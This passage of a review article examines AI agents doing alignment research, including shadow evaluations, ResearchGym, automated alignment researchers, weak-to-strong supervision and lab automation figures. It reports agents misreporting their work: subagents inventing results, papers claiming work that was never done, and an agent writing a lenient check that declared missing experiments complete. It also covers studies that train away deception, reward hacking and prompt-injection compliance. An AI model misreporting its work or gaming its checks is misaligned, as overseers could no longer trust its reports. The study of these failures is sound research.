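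Africa found one minor result interesting. Earlier research had found that training a model on a narrow set of harmful answers can make it misbehave in many other situations. The agent found that training on only the style of such answers did not have this effect. However, Africa suspected that the agent failed to produce misbehaviour largely because its datasets were small, so the result may be weak evidence about the effect of style.

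### Five failure modes in the logs

Kirgis and colleagues read the agents' logs and found five recurring problems. One was poor judgement of what a publishable paper needs. The personas agent planned to spend 36 to 48 hours comparing three methods. It tried one, saw some basic positive results, dropped the other two and stopped exploring after five hours. The finished paper relied on five hand-picked traits, and the pattern didn't hold when the agent expanded the list to ten.

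The agents also responded to criticism without much creativity. The TabPFN agent put its paper through ten rounds of AI review and revision, and each round ended in a "weak reject". The paper needed a stronger experiment or a different framing of the question, but the agent kept qualifying its claims.

Both agents revised details readily but never started over. The TabPFN agent considered six approaches and rejected them all within 14 hours. It then argued that no such alarm could exist, rather than using its more than 100 remaining hours to look for a new approach. The task may have encouraged this, since it required a paper and gave the agent no option to report failure.

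Both agents managed their resources badly. One declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its own reviewer rejected the paper again. Each agent finished with more than half its credit unspent, although it could check the balance at any time. Kirgis and colleagues suspect that models get their sense of time from human writing and so don't recognise how much they can revise in a few hours.

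The last problem was that the agents drifted from their instructions. Each had one paid credit for refine.ink, the strongest of the reviewing tools, but one agent never used it. Both papers ran onto a tenth page despite a nine-page limit, and NeurIPS could have rejected them for that without review. A run of several days produces more text than a model can read at once, so the scaffold has to condense older material, which can lose instructions.

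### Promising ideas and weak tests

Both authors said the agents' early hypotheses resembled their own first approaches. The agents tested these hypotheses on small or synthetic datasets, treated a failed test as a refutation and moved on to less ambitious ones. Africa noticed that the personas agent's hypotheses "grew narrower and less interesting as it discarded each one".

A failed test is weak evidence against an idea if the test would probably have failed even if the idea were right. Suppose an idea has a 50% chance of being right, and a small experiment would detect the effect 30% of the time if it is real and give a false positive 5% of the time otherwise. After a failed experiment, the chance that the idea is right is still about 42% (0.35 / 0.825). An agent that drops the idea at this point may be discarding its best option on little evidence.

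The TabPFN case is less clear-cut. The authors' instructions listed four features of such models that an alarm could use and warned that ignoring them would waste information. An agent that started from those features would be likely to come up with ideas like the authors' own. Nguyen agreed, from his own experience, that the signals the agent tested don't work, so the agent may have been right to drop its ideas. But he objected to its inference from a few failed signals that no internal signal could work, which he called a "proof by example" fallacy.

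Both mistakes have close equivalents in conceptual work, such as defining honesty. An agent that gave up at the first counterexample would discard definitions that a small change could fix. An agent that tried six definitions and concluded that no definition is possible would repeat the TabPFN error, and nobody could correct it by collecting more data. The shadow evaluations didn't test whether models make these mistakes as often with arguments as with experiments.

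### Accurate criticism, answered with caveats

The agents' reviewers had already identified many of the faults that the authors later found. Africa complained that the five traits looked hand-picked, and the agent's reviewer had called them "the friendliest possible case". Nguyen rejected a general claim based on a few failed signals, and the agent's reviewer had pointed out that failures with six hand-designed statistics couldn't establish it.

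The agents mostly responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. By the end, the reviewer of the personas paper complained about "a 40-line hedged block that argues with hypothetical reviewers". Part of the difficulty was that the reviews listed fatal problems alongside many minor ones, and the agents gave them similar weight. The most lenient outside tool recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents cited this in their final reports, although the other reviews were much less favourable.

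Kirgis and colleagues suggest that models may be better at judging research than at producing it. If so, developers could use those judgements to train models to do better research. But both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as accurate. A fair test would need some good papers too. The authors' verdicts were also harsher than the agents' own "weak rejects".

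The caveats at least made the papers honest. Nguyen gave the paper he graded the lowest possible score but praised how thoroughly it documented its limitations. Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented experiments to make the findings look better. Subagents invented or misreported results five times, but the main agent caught every case before the final draft.

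In conceptual work, an author can nearly always rescue an argument by narrowing its claim. For example, if a paper argues that a model is safe to release and a critic objects that the model might recognise when it is being tested, the author can add "provided that the model cannot tell a test from real use". The argument is then correct, but the people deciding on the release still don't know whether the condition holds. An agent that answers criticism this way could produce careful papers that settle very little, though its list of objections could still help a human researcher willing to rethink the argument.

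### How much weight the two rejections can bear

Two papers are a very small sample. The failures recurred in all five runs (two pilots, the two main runs and a later repeat), so they were probably not due to chance in a single run. But all five runs used the same two questions, and both were empirical.

The graders were not neutral either. They graded unblinded, had their own solutions in mind, and were also co-authors of the study. Africa wrote that the agent's paper missed the point of his own, in a side comment that he said he would leave out of a real review. Still, the most damaging criticisms didn't depend on preferring a particular solution, and the AI reviewer that saw only the finished paper made several of them too.

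Members of the core team are known for doubting that AI systems will soon improve themselves at a runaway pace. They chose the questions and interpreted the logs, so their views could have influenced the conclusions. They disclose this, and before the runs they surveyed twelve co-authors with more varied opinions, whose median estimate was a 30% chance that the original authors would give a paper at least a weak accept. Outsiders can check one case in full, but the team is withholding the agent's TabPFN paper and detailed logs until the original paper is public.

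The scaffold may also have held the agents back. Because of the OpenClaw bug, the TabPFN agent lost its working context 14 times and the personas agent five times, though both papers failed in similar ways. To test this explanation, the team repeated the TabPFN experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's Codex. The new agent's experiments were also too small, and it made no original contribution. It had the opposite problem with resources, spending all $3,000 in just over two days with nearly 100 hours left. It improved on the first attempt by using a real dataset that had changed over time or between settings.

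The repeat makes it unlikely that Opus 4.8 or OpenClaw alone caused the failures, but it is weaker evidence than the main runs because it covers only one paper and the team reports no scores from that paper's authors. The team also spent less time refining the Codex scaffold.

The co-authors disagree about whether the underlying problem was a lack of creativity. Some think the agents reasoned badly, and others think they became locked into their first approach. An agent that is locked in might do better if its scaffold forced it to start again with an empty context, but an agent without good ideas would probably fail again. The agents could have handed the question to a fresh subagent, but they rarely did.

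The test was easier than real research in one respect, because the authors had already found a question worth answering. Fujimura's agents had to find their own questions, and Fujimura concludes that such agents now most need to improve at formulating questions that matter.

### Similar failures when there is a score

The lack of a clear target might explain why the agents stopped early and misjudged their results, but Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026) found similar problems in *ResearchGym*, where the tasks had one. They took five papers recognized at major conferences in 2025 and removed each paper's new method, leaving the data, the older methods and the scoring program. An agent running GPT-5 had to invent its own method and try to beat the older ones.

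The agent succeeded in one of 15 runs and completed an average of 26.5% of the 39 smaller tasks that made up the five projects. Its scores stopped improving after about nine hours. Garikaparthi and colleagues describe it as impatient, poor at managing its time and overconfident in weak hypotheses. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, running in their developers' scaffolds, showed a similar pattern.

In the one success, however, the agent's method for explaining predictions about time series outperformed the published paper's method. The automatic score made this success easy to spot, whereas someone would have had to read every attempt at the personas question to find one. The comparison between the two studies is rough because the ResearchGym agents were older and had much smaller budgets, typically $10 to $20 per run.

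Kirgis and colleagues also point to a natural sciences study from about the same time, *Real Science Is Harder Than Benchmarks* (Ahmed, Amale and colleagues, 2026). In it, specialised AI systems produced full papers, and experts compared each with a human original. The originals were already public, so the systems might have encountered the answers, but the experts had not written the originals and so had less reason to favour them.

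### Follow-up tests with newer models

Kirgis and colleagues don't appear to have published results yet from the shadow evaluations they planned with newer models. The closest substitute is *Into the Unknown* (2026), for which Lee, Kim and colleagues worked with ten scientists, most of them from US national laboratories. The scientists proposed 15 unpublished follow-ups to their own papers, in fields such as quantum computing and plasma physics, and specified what a successful paper must include. About half the projects were exploratory, with no single measure to improve.

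Nine agents each attempted all 15 projects, with no time limit. None of the 135 papers met every condition. The table shows the results for the Claude and GPT models.

| Model | Papers that passed every integrity check, out of 15 | Share of the project's other requirements met |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 60% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0 | 67% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 71% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4 | 80% |
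| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 | 75% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 | 84% |

Requiring a paper to meet every condition is harsh, and 128 of the 135 lacked some required file or record, which doesn't necessarily make the research bad. But 83 also missed the scientific targets, and 68 claimed work that the agent had not done. Nine of those 68 came from Claude Opus 4.8 and one from GPT-6 Astra. Kirgis and colleagues observed much more honesty in Opus 4.8, possibly because they had told their main agent to double-check its subagents' work.

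Lee and colleagues inspected a random sample of 64 runs and found that the agent was too lenient in checking its own work in 58 of them. For example, Claude Fable 5 left four planned experiments off its schedule, then wrote a program that checked for missing experiments against that same schedule. The program reported that all 41 were complete. In 34 runs, the agent recognised that it had missed a requirement but documented the shortfall or settled for a weaker solution, much as the agents in the shadow evaluations had added caveats.

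The newer models' higher scores are encouraging, but the scientists only set the conditions, and GPT-6 Astra graded all the papers, including its own. A model may also get better at meeting detailed requirements without getting better at choosing them, which the shadow evaluations had left to the agents.

OpenAI has since released GPT-6.2 Astra, which none of these studies tested. In his early review, *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Zvi Mowshowitz writes that the model can solve extremely hard problems but often misjudges what the user wants. He also finds it very good at producing work that an AI grader will rate highly, so human graders would be even more important in a shadow evaluation of this model.

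## AI agents on alignment problems that can be scored

Claude Opus 4.8, which wrote the two rejected papers on open research questions, did much better on alignment problems that a benchmark can score. In August 2026, Chen and colleagues reported that agents running this model had found ways to reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour in small language models. They call these agents automated alignment researchers because they propose, run and revise alignment experiments. Chen and colleagues consider research that a benchmark can score safer to automate than hard-to-supervise work, where Bowkis and colleagues argue that errors could go unnoticed.

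### How the agents searched for methods

The ten failures include deception, sycophancy (giving up a true answer to agree with the user), privacy violations, and complying with disguised harmful requests. For each failure, Chen and colleagues picked an open model with 2 to 7 billion parameters and a lot of room to improve. The agents working on deception, for example, trained Google's Gemma-2-2B.

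Four agents first searched the literature and wrote a shared survey of known methods, with enough detail to reproduce each one. Five researcher agents worked on the failure in parallel. Each one read the survey and a leaderboard of results, ranked a few candidate methods, and described its first choice in a short paper before it had any results. It then trained the small model for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor and sent it to a separate program for scoring. After sharing the result and code with the other four, it started again in a fresh session with notes on what it had already tried. The agents repeated this until the scores stopped improving, for at most 48 hours.

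The agents knew which benchmarks would be used for scoring and how the untrained model scored on them, but never saw the test questions. They couldn't use a stronger model to write training examples, so about three-quarters of their methods trained the small model partly on its own answers. In this study and the earlier one described below, the researchers restricted what the agents could access and disqualified any attempts they caught to game the score.

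In the best deception method, the agent first asked Gemma-2-2B ordinary questions and recorded its answers. It then added pressure to the same questions, such as an offer of a tip for saying what the user wants to hear, and trained the model to answer as it had before. A model trained only on these examples might learn to ignore or contradict anything a user adds. The agent therefore included pairs of examples that differed only in whether a statement in the prompt was true, and trained the model to correct the false statement and accept the true one.

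### How the score combines several benchmarks

Each failure has three to five benchmarks, and the agents tried to maximise the geometric mean of the shares of the gap that a method closes on them. To get the geometric mean of three shares, one multiplies them and takes the cube root. For shares of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2:

(0.8 × 0.5 × 0.2)^(1/3) = 0.08^(1/3) ≈ 0.43

The ordinary average would be 0.5. If the last share were 0 instead of 0.2, the ordinary average would still be 0.43, but the geometric mean would be 0. A method also gets 0 overall if it makes the model worse on any benchmark, so an agent can't neglect one benchmark and make up for it on the others.

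The overall score can therefore be much lower than the share of the gap closed on most benchmarks. The best sycophancy method closed 68% of the gap on one benchmark and 33% on another. Its overall score was about 26%, which implies that it closed less than a tenth of the gap on the third.

Using several benchmarks seems to have been necessary. In a separate test, a team of agents optimised for a single benchmark of prompt injection, in which a model obeys an instruction hidden in a document. Their best method closed 71% of the gap on that benchmark. On two others it closed 2% and −12%, meaning it made the model slightly worse on the second. Three more teams each optimised for one benchmark of disguised harmful requests, and their best methods made almost no difference on average on the benchmarks they hadn't optimised for.

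### Results beyond the agents' own benchmarks

According to Anthropic, whose fellowship programme supported the work, the agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. These figures come from the benchmarks the agents were trying to raise scores on, so it matters more whether the methods worked elsewhere.

For each failure, Chen and colleagues kept one benchmark hidden from the agents. The top method on the leaderboard beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark for all ten failures. The researchers then applied whichever leading method had the best hidden score to models 1.8 to 4.7 times the size of the original, and the improvement persisted.

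They also audited the trained models with Petri, an open-source tool in which one language model invents scenarios to provoke bad behaviour and another grades the conversations. Claude Sonnet 4.6 filled both roles, and each conversation lasted one, three or five turns. The trained models behaved better than the untrained ones for almost every type of failure and conversation length.

For two failures, Chen and colleagues also audited lower-ranked methods. The table gives the average grades on a scale from 1 (safest) to 10 (worst).

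| Model audited | Deception | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| Trained with a method at the bottom of the ranking | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| Trained with a method a tenth of the way up | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Trained with a method near the middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Trained with the best method | 5.7 | 2.1 |

The middling methods did about as well in the audit as the best ones, so the last part of the search may have improved benchmark scores more than behaviour. However, Chen and colleagues audited only four methods for each failure, and they note that small models may have little room left to improve. Even the best deception method left Gemma-2-2B with a fairly bad grade, although it had closed 82% of the gap on the benchmarks.

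Training with these methods also made all ten models worse at following detailed instructions, and five of them lost between 9.5 and 12 percentage points on a test of this skill. Chen and colleagues rejected any method that significantly damaged general ability, but their tests were so small that a drop usually had to exceed about 11 to 13 points to count as significant.

In a more ambitious test, Claude Sonnet 5 had to address all ten failures together in an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that had not yet had most of Anthropic's alignment training. Sonnet 5 could change only the training data. In about 60 hours it tried more than 50 datasets, and the best closed 65% of the gap on a Petri audit, compared with 72% for the released version of Opus 4.8.

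Sonnet 5's best dataset had about 2,400 examples, and Anthropic calls this roughly 15,000 times more efficient than its own procedure. That figure overstates the agent's advantage, because Sonnet 5 was optimising the same audit that produced the 65%, while Anthropic's training has to cover many behaviours that the audit doesn't measure. The early version had also already received some training on alignment data. Still, the result suggests that an agent can quickly fix specific, measurable faults in a model stronger than itself.

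### The comparison with 28 researchers

Chen and colleagues paid 28 people for 30 ideas on seven of the ten failures. The participants had worked in technical AI safety for 2.5 years on average, and each had written a paper on at least one of the failures. They had up to eight hours for each idea and followed the same rules as the agents. They could use AI to search for papers or help with the writing, but the concept had to be their own. The research team then implemented each idea and trained the model with it three times.

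The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, and the agents needed an average of 6.4 hours of searching to get ahead. Running an agent cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 an hour for a researcher.

Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, partly because the human researchers couldn't test and revise their ideas. On three of the seven failures, no human idea scored above zero while preserving the model's general abilities. A first attempt can easily score zero under this system, because failing one benchmark is enough. An agent that scored zero could read the results and fix the problem.

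The other reason is that the agents' figure is the best of about 150 scored methods, and the best of many noisy measurements is usually too high. If 150 methods were equally good and the random error in each score had a standard deviation of about 3 points, the highest score would on average be about 8 points above the true value. The researchers contributed only about four ideas per failure, so they had fewer chances to get a lucky score.

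Anthropic's summary also makes the agents' lead in the deception result look larger than it was. A chart there compares the average of the agents' best results over several runs, which closed 85% of the gap, with the average of all the human ideas, which closed 20%. According to the text, Claude's best method did 20% better than the best human proposal. That would mean the best human proposal closed between 62% and 71% of the gap, depending on how one reads "20% better".

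That proposal was also very similar to the agents' best method. Both trained the model to give the same answer under pressure as it gives to a neutral question, using the model's own honest answers as the target. The human version concentrated on questions where the model had given in to pressure, while the agent added its pairs of true and false statements. At least for deception, much of the agents' advantage may therefore have come from being able to test and adjust a method, which requires a score, rather than from a better basic idea.

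### Human starting points and surprising methods

Chen and colleagues tested whether human ideas were better starting points than the agents' own. They began each of 30 new runs with one of the human ideas. The agents had to implement it faithfully before changing it, but could abandon it if something else clearly worked better. These agents did about as well as agents that chose their own direction in 30 other runs.

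Giving the five agents in a team five different human ideas didn't help either. On disguised harmful requests, these teams began with a wider range of methods than the others, but the difference disappeared within about 20 attempts. The teams without any human idea finished slightly ahead. Chen and colleagues add that the experiment can't show whether human ideas are useful in general, because agents in every run had read the same survey of published methods.

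The agents relied heavily on that literature. For sycophancy, 98% of their methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, a variation on a published technique. For power seeking, 95% trained the model to prefer one answer over another, which is also a standard approach. Other studies found a similarly narrow range of ideas, but here it did little visible harm. Scores kept rising while the range stayed flat or shrank slightly, perhaps because an established technique leaves plenty of room for tuning.

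Chen and colleagues repeated the search on sycophancy and power seeking to see whether less obvious methods would do better. Claude Sonnet 5 searched the web for earlier work and rated how surprising each proposed method was, from 1 to 100. A score between 21 and 40 means an obvious combination of standard techniques, and one between 61 and 80 means a combination or new component that most researchers wouldn't think to try. An agent could train a model only if its method scored above 60, but it could submit as many proposals as it liked.

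The winning method's novelty score rose from 39 to 64 for sycophancy and from 42 to 66 for power seeking, while the human ideas scored 36 and 41. The increases mainly show that the agents could satisfy the filter, which passed only methods that the judge had scored above 60. Language models gave all the ratings, and Gupta and Pruthi's audit found that such models can miss earlier work even when they search for it. A score of 64 is therefore some evidence that a method isn't the usual approach, but poor evidence that nobody has published it.

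The scores also don't measure whether a surprising method is good. On the benchmarks, the filtered searches matched or beat the ordinary ones. In the Petri audits, the surprising method for power seeking was much safer than the ordinary one, but the surprising method for sycophancy was worse and barely improved on the untrained model. There was only one filtered search for each failure, so either result could be luck. The filter may still be useful for moving a model away from its default ideas, if something else can then pick out the new ideas that work, as the benchmarks did in these runs.

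### Learning from a weaker teacher

Four months earlier, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had given agents a single problem, closer to a central worry in alignment, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*. If AI systems become more capable than people, people will have to supervise systems whose work they can't fully check. The study simulates this with two language models. A weak model labels training examples, with some mistakes, and a strong model learns from those labels. The goal is for the strong model to perform as well as if it had learned from correct labels.

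The score is again the share of a gap that a method closes, but this gap runs from the weak teacher's accuracy to the accuracy the strong model reaches when it trains on correct labels. If the teacher were right 60% of the time and the strong model could reach 80% with correct labels, a method that got the strong model to 75% would close 15 of the 20 points and score 0.75.

The main task was to predict which of two chatbot answers people prefer. The teacher was a Qwen model with half a billion parameters, and the student was one with four billion. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods, and their best score was 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.97 in five days, working 800 hours in total and costing about $18,000.

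The agents' 0.97 is far above the researchers' 0.23, but the comparison is uneven. The two researchers spent a week tuning existing methods, while the agents could invent new ones and had far more working hours. The agents could also submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked, so the test data helped select the winning method, and part of the 0.97 is probably specific to that data.

Tests on other tasks support this. *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), Anthropic's summary of the study, reports that the researchers applied the two best methods to checking mathematics and code. They could adjust the settings but not the methods themselves.

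| Method | Chatbot answers | Mathematics | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.47 |
| Second best | Lower than 0.97 | 0.75 | Worse than the weak teacher |

The best method transferred well to mathematics and moderately to code, where it still scored twice as high as the human baseline. The second-best method relied on the strong model's initial predictions, which were much less accurate for code.

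Wen and colleagues then tried one of the leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's own training system. This method estimates how often the weak teacher is wrong on different kinds of examples, then uses the strong model's preferences to correct the labels. It improved the result by 0.5 points, too little to distinguish from noise. Sonnet 4's measured preferences were too weak to correct many labels, and Wen and colleagues suspect that a better way of measuring them would help. Anthropic calls this the agents' most effective method, but it scored 0.78 in the full report, so the method that scored 0.97 was apparently not tested at this scale.

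Human guidance did help in this study. Each of the nine agents started with a different, deliberately vague suggestion, such as looking inside the model or giving some training examples more weight. Agents without these suggestions soon settled on similar ideas and scored almost three times the human baseline, compared with about four times for agents that had them. This seems to conflict with the August result, but the agents in August received complete proposals, whereas a vague suggestion leaves an agent free to work out its own method. Wen and colleagues also found in early trials that agents did much worse when they had to choose from a large pool of specific ideas that Claude had written in advance. The size of the benefit from vague suggestions is uncertain because the researchers ran nine agents in each of their two main conditions, on one dataset.

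### What people had decided beforehand

In both studies, people had answered the conceptual questions before the agents started. For the August study, Chen and colleagues defined each failure and chose the benchmarks to represent it. The table shows four of their choices.

| Failure | What counts as the failure | Some of the tests that count towards the score | Hidden test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power seeking | Taking covert or harmful actions for an advantage the model doesn't need | Choices in text-based adventure games | Other games from the same collection |
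| Social bias | Letting a person's demographic group shape what the model writes | Reference letters and professional biographies | Short stories about people in various occupations |
| Privacy violation | Revealing or acting on personal information where the model should not | Three benchmarks on the proper use of personal information | Cases under the EU's data protection law |
| Reward hacking | Exploiting a stand-in for the goal instead of doing what the user wants | Tampering with the rules for grading its own work | Choices between reward and ethics in adventure games |

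Each row contains disputable assumptions. A model that stops grabbing power in an adventure game may or may not be less likely to seek it when managing a company's computers. An agent can lower the rate of such choices in the game, but its score doesn't reward it for checking whether the game is a good test.

Even the hidden tests depend on a theory of what the failure is. Chen and colleagues treat lying under pressure and lying on instruction as separate problems with different causes, and they required each hidden test to involve the same cause as the benchmarks. If the two kinds of lying actually share a cause, the hidden test for deception was too narrow.

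People also had to decide what counted as success. In one run, agents spent a week training a model with 32 billion parameters to do better on ten safety measures at once. The version with the highest combined score reached 48 out of 100, but Chen and colleagues rejected it because they had ruled that a model must not refuse harmless requests measurably more often than before. The version they chose scored 22. The rejected version was safer on nine of the ten measures, and its average rating for needless refusal was 1.9 on a scale from 1 (none) to 10 (refusing something plainly harmless). A developer who cared more about safety than helpfulness might have chosen it instead, and benchmarks can't determine which choice is right.

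The weak-to-strong study uses a small model to stand in for people and a larger one to stand in for a future AI system, but people's mistakes about a very capable system may not resemble a small model's mistakes about chatbot answers. The researchers could calculate a score only because they already had the correct labels, which nobody would have in the situation the study is meant to represent. Anthropic says that it deliberately chose a problem "unusually well-suited to automation" and that most alignment problems are less neat.

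Chen and colleagues seem to have become more careful about this point. They titled the first version of their paper *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* and wrote that "an objective benchmark, not a fallible human, decides whether a fix works". In the later version, they dropped "Reliably" from the title, added "Well-characterized", and described the benchmarks as specified in advance by people instead of as objective.

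Wen and colleagues expect the main bottleneck in alignment research to move from proposing and running experiments to designing evaluations. A new or very rare kind of misbehaviour may have no benchmark, so agents would have no score to improve. Chen and colleagues suggest building a tool to generate a realistic test from a few examples of a new failure. Someone would still have to recognise first that the model had done something wrong in those examples.

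## Reported AI contributions to alignment writing

Researchers also use language models in their everyday work, and some of their publications describe how. These accounts include writing tasks that no benchmark could score, so they are closer to conceptual alignment work than the experiments with automated alignment researchers are. But they are case reports, in which one person describes one project from memory or notes, without a comparison.

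To interpret a case, a reader needs to know who posed the question, supplied the argument, wrote the text, and checked it, and whether the author reported failed attempts. An author could use "written with help from Claude" to describe a model turning a person's dictated argument into clear prose, or a model given only a topic finding an objection that experts had missed. The first shows that the model can write, while the second is conceptual work. A success on the third attempt is also stronger evidence of ability than one on the three-hundredth.

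### An experiment designed and run by Claude Code

In 2026, alignment researcher Florian Dietz gave an unusually detailed account of working with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running Claude Opus 4.6. He explained an idea he calls Deliberate Epistemic Uncertainty, and Claude simplified it into a two-by-two experiment, which varies two factors and compares the four combinations. Claude then designed the protocol, wrote the code, generated the inputs and made 400 calls to language models. Eight subagents graded the responses in batches of 50, and Claude wrote up the qualitative analysis. The work took about a day, including roughly two hours of Dietz's time.

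Dietz supplied the question and the central idea, and Claude did most of the rest. The simplification was probably the most conceptual part of Claude's work, because it required deciding which of the idea's implications an experiment could measure. Even in that step, Dietz chose which models to test and how to grade them, and he pushed back on Claude's framing. He thinks neither of them could have produced the result alone.

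Claude was weakest at checking. A fault in the data affected 68% of the runs, and only one of the eight subagents reported it. If each call counts as one run, 272 responses were faulty, which is more than five batches' worth, so at least five of the other seven subagents graded faulty responses without reporting the problem. Claude also began writing ordinary evaluation code after agreeing with Dietz to use subagents. Dietz counts catching these errors among his own contributions.

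Dietz openly describes what went wrong within the project. But he doesn't report how many other ideas he had tried this way, so his account can't show how often this kind of collaboration works.

### Models as writing assistants

Most of the other disclosures concern wording. Neel Nanda, who studies what happens inside language models, says language models helped him substantially with four widely read posts. One gives career advice, and the others are at least partly conceptual work because they argue about research strategy, such as how people in his field can help advanced AI go well. Nanda often dictates a full rough draft, gives the recording to Gemini with samples of his earlier writing, and edits the result. Most of the argument therefore comes from his dictation.

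Nanda disclosed this in the comments on *New LessWrong Editor! (Also, an update to our LLM policy.)*, an announcement by LessWrong, a discussion site that publishes a lot of alignment research. Another commenter was two-thirds of the way through a long series of posts drafted in a similar way with Claude, and hadn't noticed Claude adding or dropping any points.

One LessWrong user, who gives Claude unpolished thoughts to turn into coherent text, describes a larger contribution. The user says Claude often makes interesting points that the user hadn't considered and can then develop. Of these accounts, this one comes closest to describing a model that supplies arguments, but it includes no example.

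Readers disagree about the quality of the results. One commenter on the announcement says that posts have never seemed worth the time when the writer admits to moderate use of a model. Another replies that posts by alignment researcher Jan Kulveit, which this commenter believes he writes with a model, have almost always been valuable. Neither commenter distinguishes the quality of a model's ideas from the quality of its prose.

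The most specific complaint about content concerns a LessWrong post on solar storms, a topic unrelated to alignment. Its author had used a language model for research, and the site had selected it for promotion. Jeffrey Heninger, another user, showed the post to an expert and reported that "The plasma physics in this post is mostly wrong." A moderator who had just defended the post then tentatively accepted that it contained more errors than they would have wanted, but still thought its main thesis held. In a dispute about the motives of future AI systems, there might be no expert whose verdict other readers would accept.

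### LessWrong's rules on model-written text

LessWrong's first rules on AI writing, in *Policy for LLM Writing on LessWrong*, allowed AI-written text in labelled, collapsible sections. Outside those sections, writers who used AI had to spend at least one minute per 50 words, verify all the information, and avoid the typical style of an AI assistant. The moderators admit that the style requirement amounted to a ban on AI writing, and that they enforced it fairly consistently on new users but very inconsistently on established ones.

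The current rules, which date from about March 2026, let authors include AI text in marked blocks that name the model. The table shows what authors have to mark.

| How the author produced the text | Marked block required? |
|---|---|
| A model wrote it | Yes |
| A model wrote it and a person edited it | Yes |
| A person wrote it and a model substantially rewrote it | Yes |
| A person wrote it and a model edited it lightly | No |
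| A person wrote it, using arguments, facts or examples developed with a model | No |
| Code | No |

One moderator explains that light editing means changing a few scattered sentences, and heavy editing means rewriting several sentences in a row or adding paragraphs. LessWrong's automatic detector rejects posts that look too much like unmarked AI writing. The site now applies it to established users as well as new ones, and planned to make it stricter. Moderators are unlikely to approve a new user's post if it consists mostly of blocks marked as AI writing.

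The announcement sets no separate rule for the Alignment Forum, a smaller site for technical alignment research that the same team runs. Posts there also appear on LessWrong, so the same rules presumably apply.

The rules exist mainly because readers treat a post as testimony about what its author thinks. When a person writes "I was surprised by this result", readers learn something about that person's expectations, but if a model wrote the sentence, perhaps nobody was surprised. A model editing a draft may also add a qualifier or replace a word in a way that changes the meaning, and the author may overlook it. A reader who asks about a confident claim may then learn that the author isn't confident of it. Another moderator worries more that publishing a statement implies somebody found it interesting enough to include, which may not be true of a model's text.

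These reasons concern the author's relationship to the words, so the rules don't require authors to disclose where an argument came from. One commenter called the rule against borrowing a model's language unworkable, because terms a model suggests can become part of how an author thinks about a subject. A moderator replied that the rule applies to whole phrases, such as the headings models often write, and not to terms or useful ways of dividing up a subject. An author could therefore take the central concept of a post on what honesty means for AI systems from a model, explain it in their own words, and not have to mention the model. One reader objected that they cared more about which facts and arguments came from a model than about who had written the sentences.

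The rules may also discourage disclosure of the AI writing they do cover. Nanda said that if he had been required to label his four posts, he would have broken the rule or published them on a personal blog, because he expects readers to take the label as a sign of low quality. Another user mostly skips labelled sections. Moderators told Nanda that his posts didn't need labels, and the detector had given all four a score of 0.0, so a count of AI-assisted posts based on labels or detector scores would have missed them.

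### Two developers' measures of automation

AI companies can see much more of how their own researchers use models than outsiders can, and two of them published figures in September 2026. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* claims that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development as of August, up from less than 1% in February.

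"Leads" is level 4 on a scale from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. The scale runs from 0, where AI plays no part, to 5, where it works without people. At level 4, a model completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. At level 3, it can do large parts of a task under close direction. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that over 90% of the measured work had reached at least level 3 and none had reached level 5. Anthropic based the figures on Slack messages and other internal records, and used its own models to rate the work.

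OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) claims that the company has built an "automated research intern". OpenAI defines this as a system that can complete clearly specified research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities and decide which ideas and results to pursue. OpenAI based this claim on its own measurements, and it used an AI classifier to judge whether agents had succeeded at researchers' tasks. Over half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention.

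Neither company reports a separate figure for conceptual alignment work. Anthropic's 26% covers both engineering and research, which Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes as two broad categories of work. If conceptual alignment made up 1% of the total, having Claude lead all of it rather than none would raise the overall figure by only one percentage point.

OpenAI's success rates include only tasks for which the company could find a true outcome, which probably excludes most questions that people have to settle by argument. OpenAI also sorted its agents' output using Epoch AI's list of tasks in AI research, and found that very little of the text was high-level planning. That is weak evidence about how much the agents' planning mattered, because a good decision about what to study may take one sentence while the code for the study takes thousands of lines.

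Outside evidence on Anthropic has similar limits. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, studied the company's internal data for about 11 weeks and interviewed its staff. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, probably in large part because of AI. METR warned that the speed-up might not extend to "messy" tasks that are harder to define. METR also concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own, according to a post by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

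Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) notes that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers move faster. For the same reason, the public might not hear about an important conceptual contribution that a model made inside a company.

### How much the lack of documented cases shows

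Published accounts of a language model making an original conceptual contribution to alignment are very rare. In the accounts above, either a person supplied the central idea or the author gave too little detail to judge what the model had added. Nobody describes a model refuting an important alignment argument. This is some evidence that it hasn't happened, since an author whose model had found a decisive objection would have good reason to report it.

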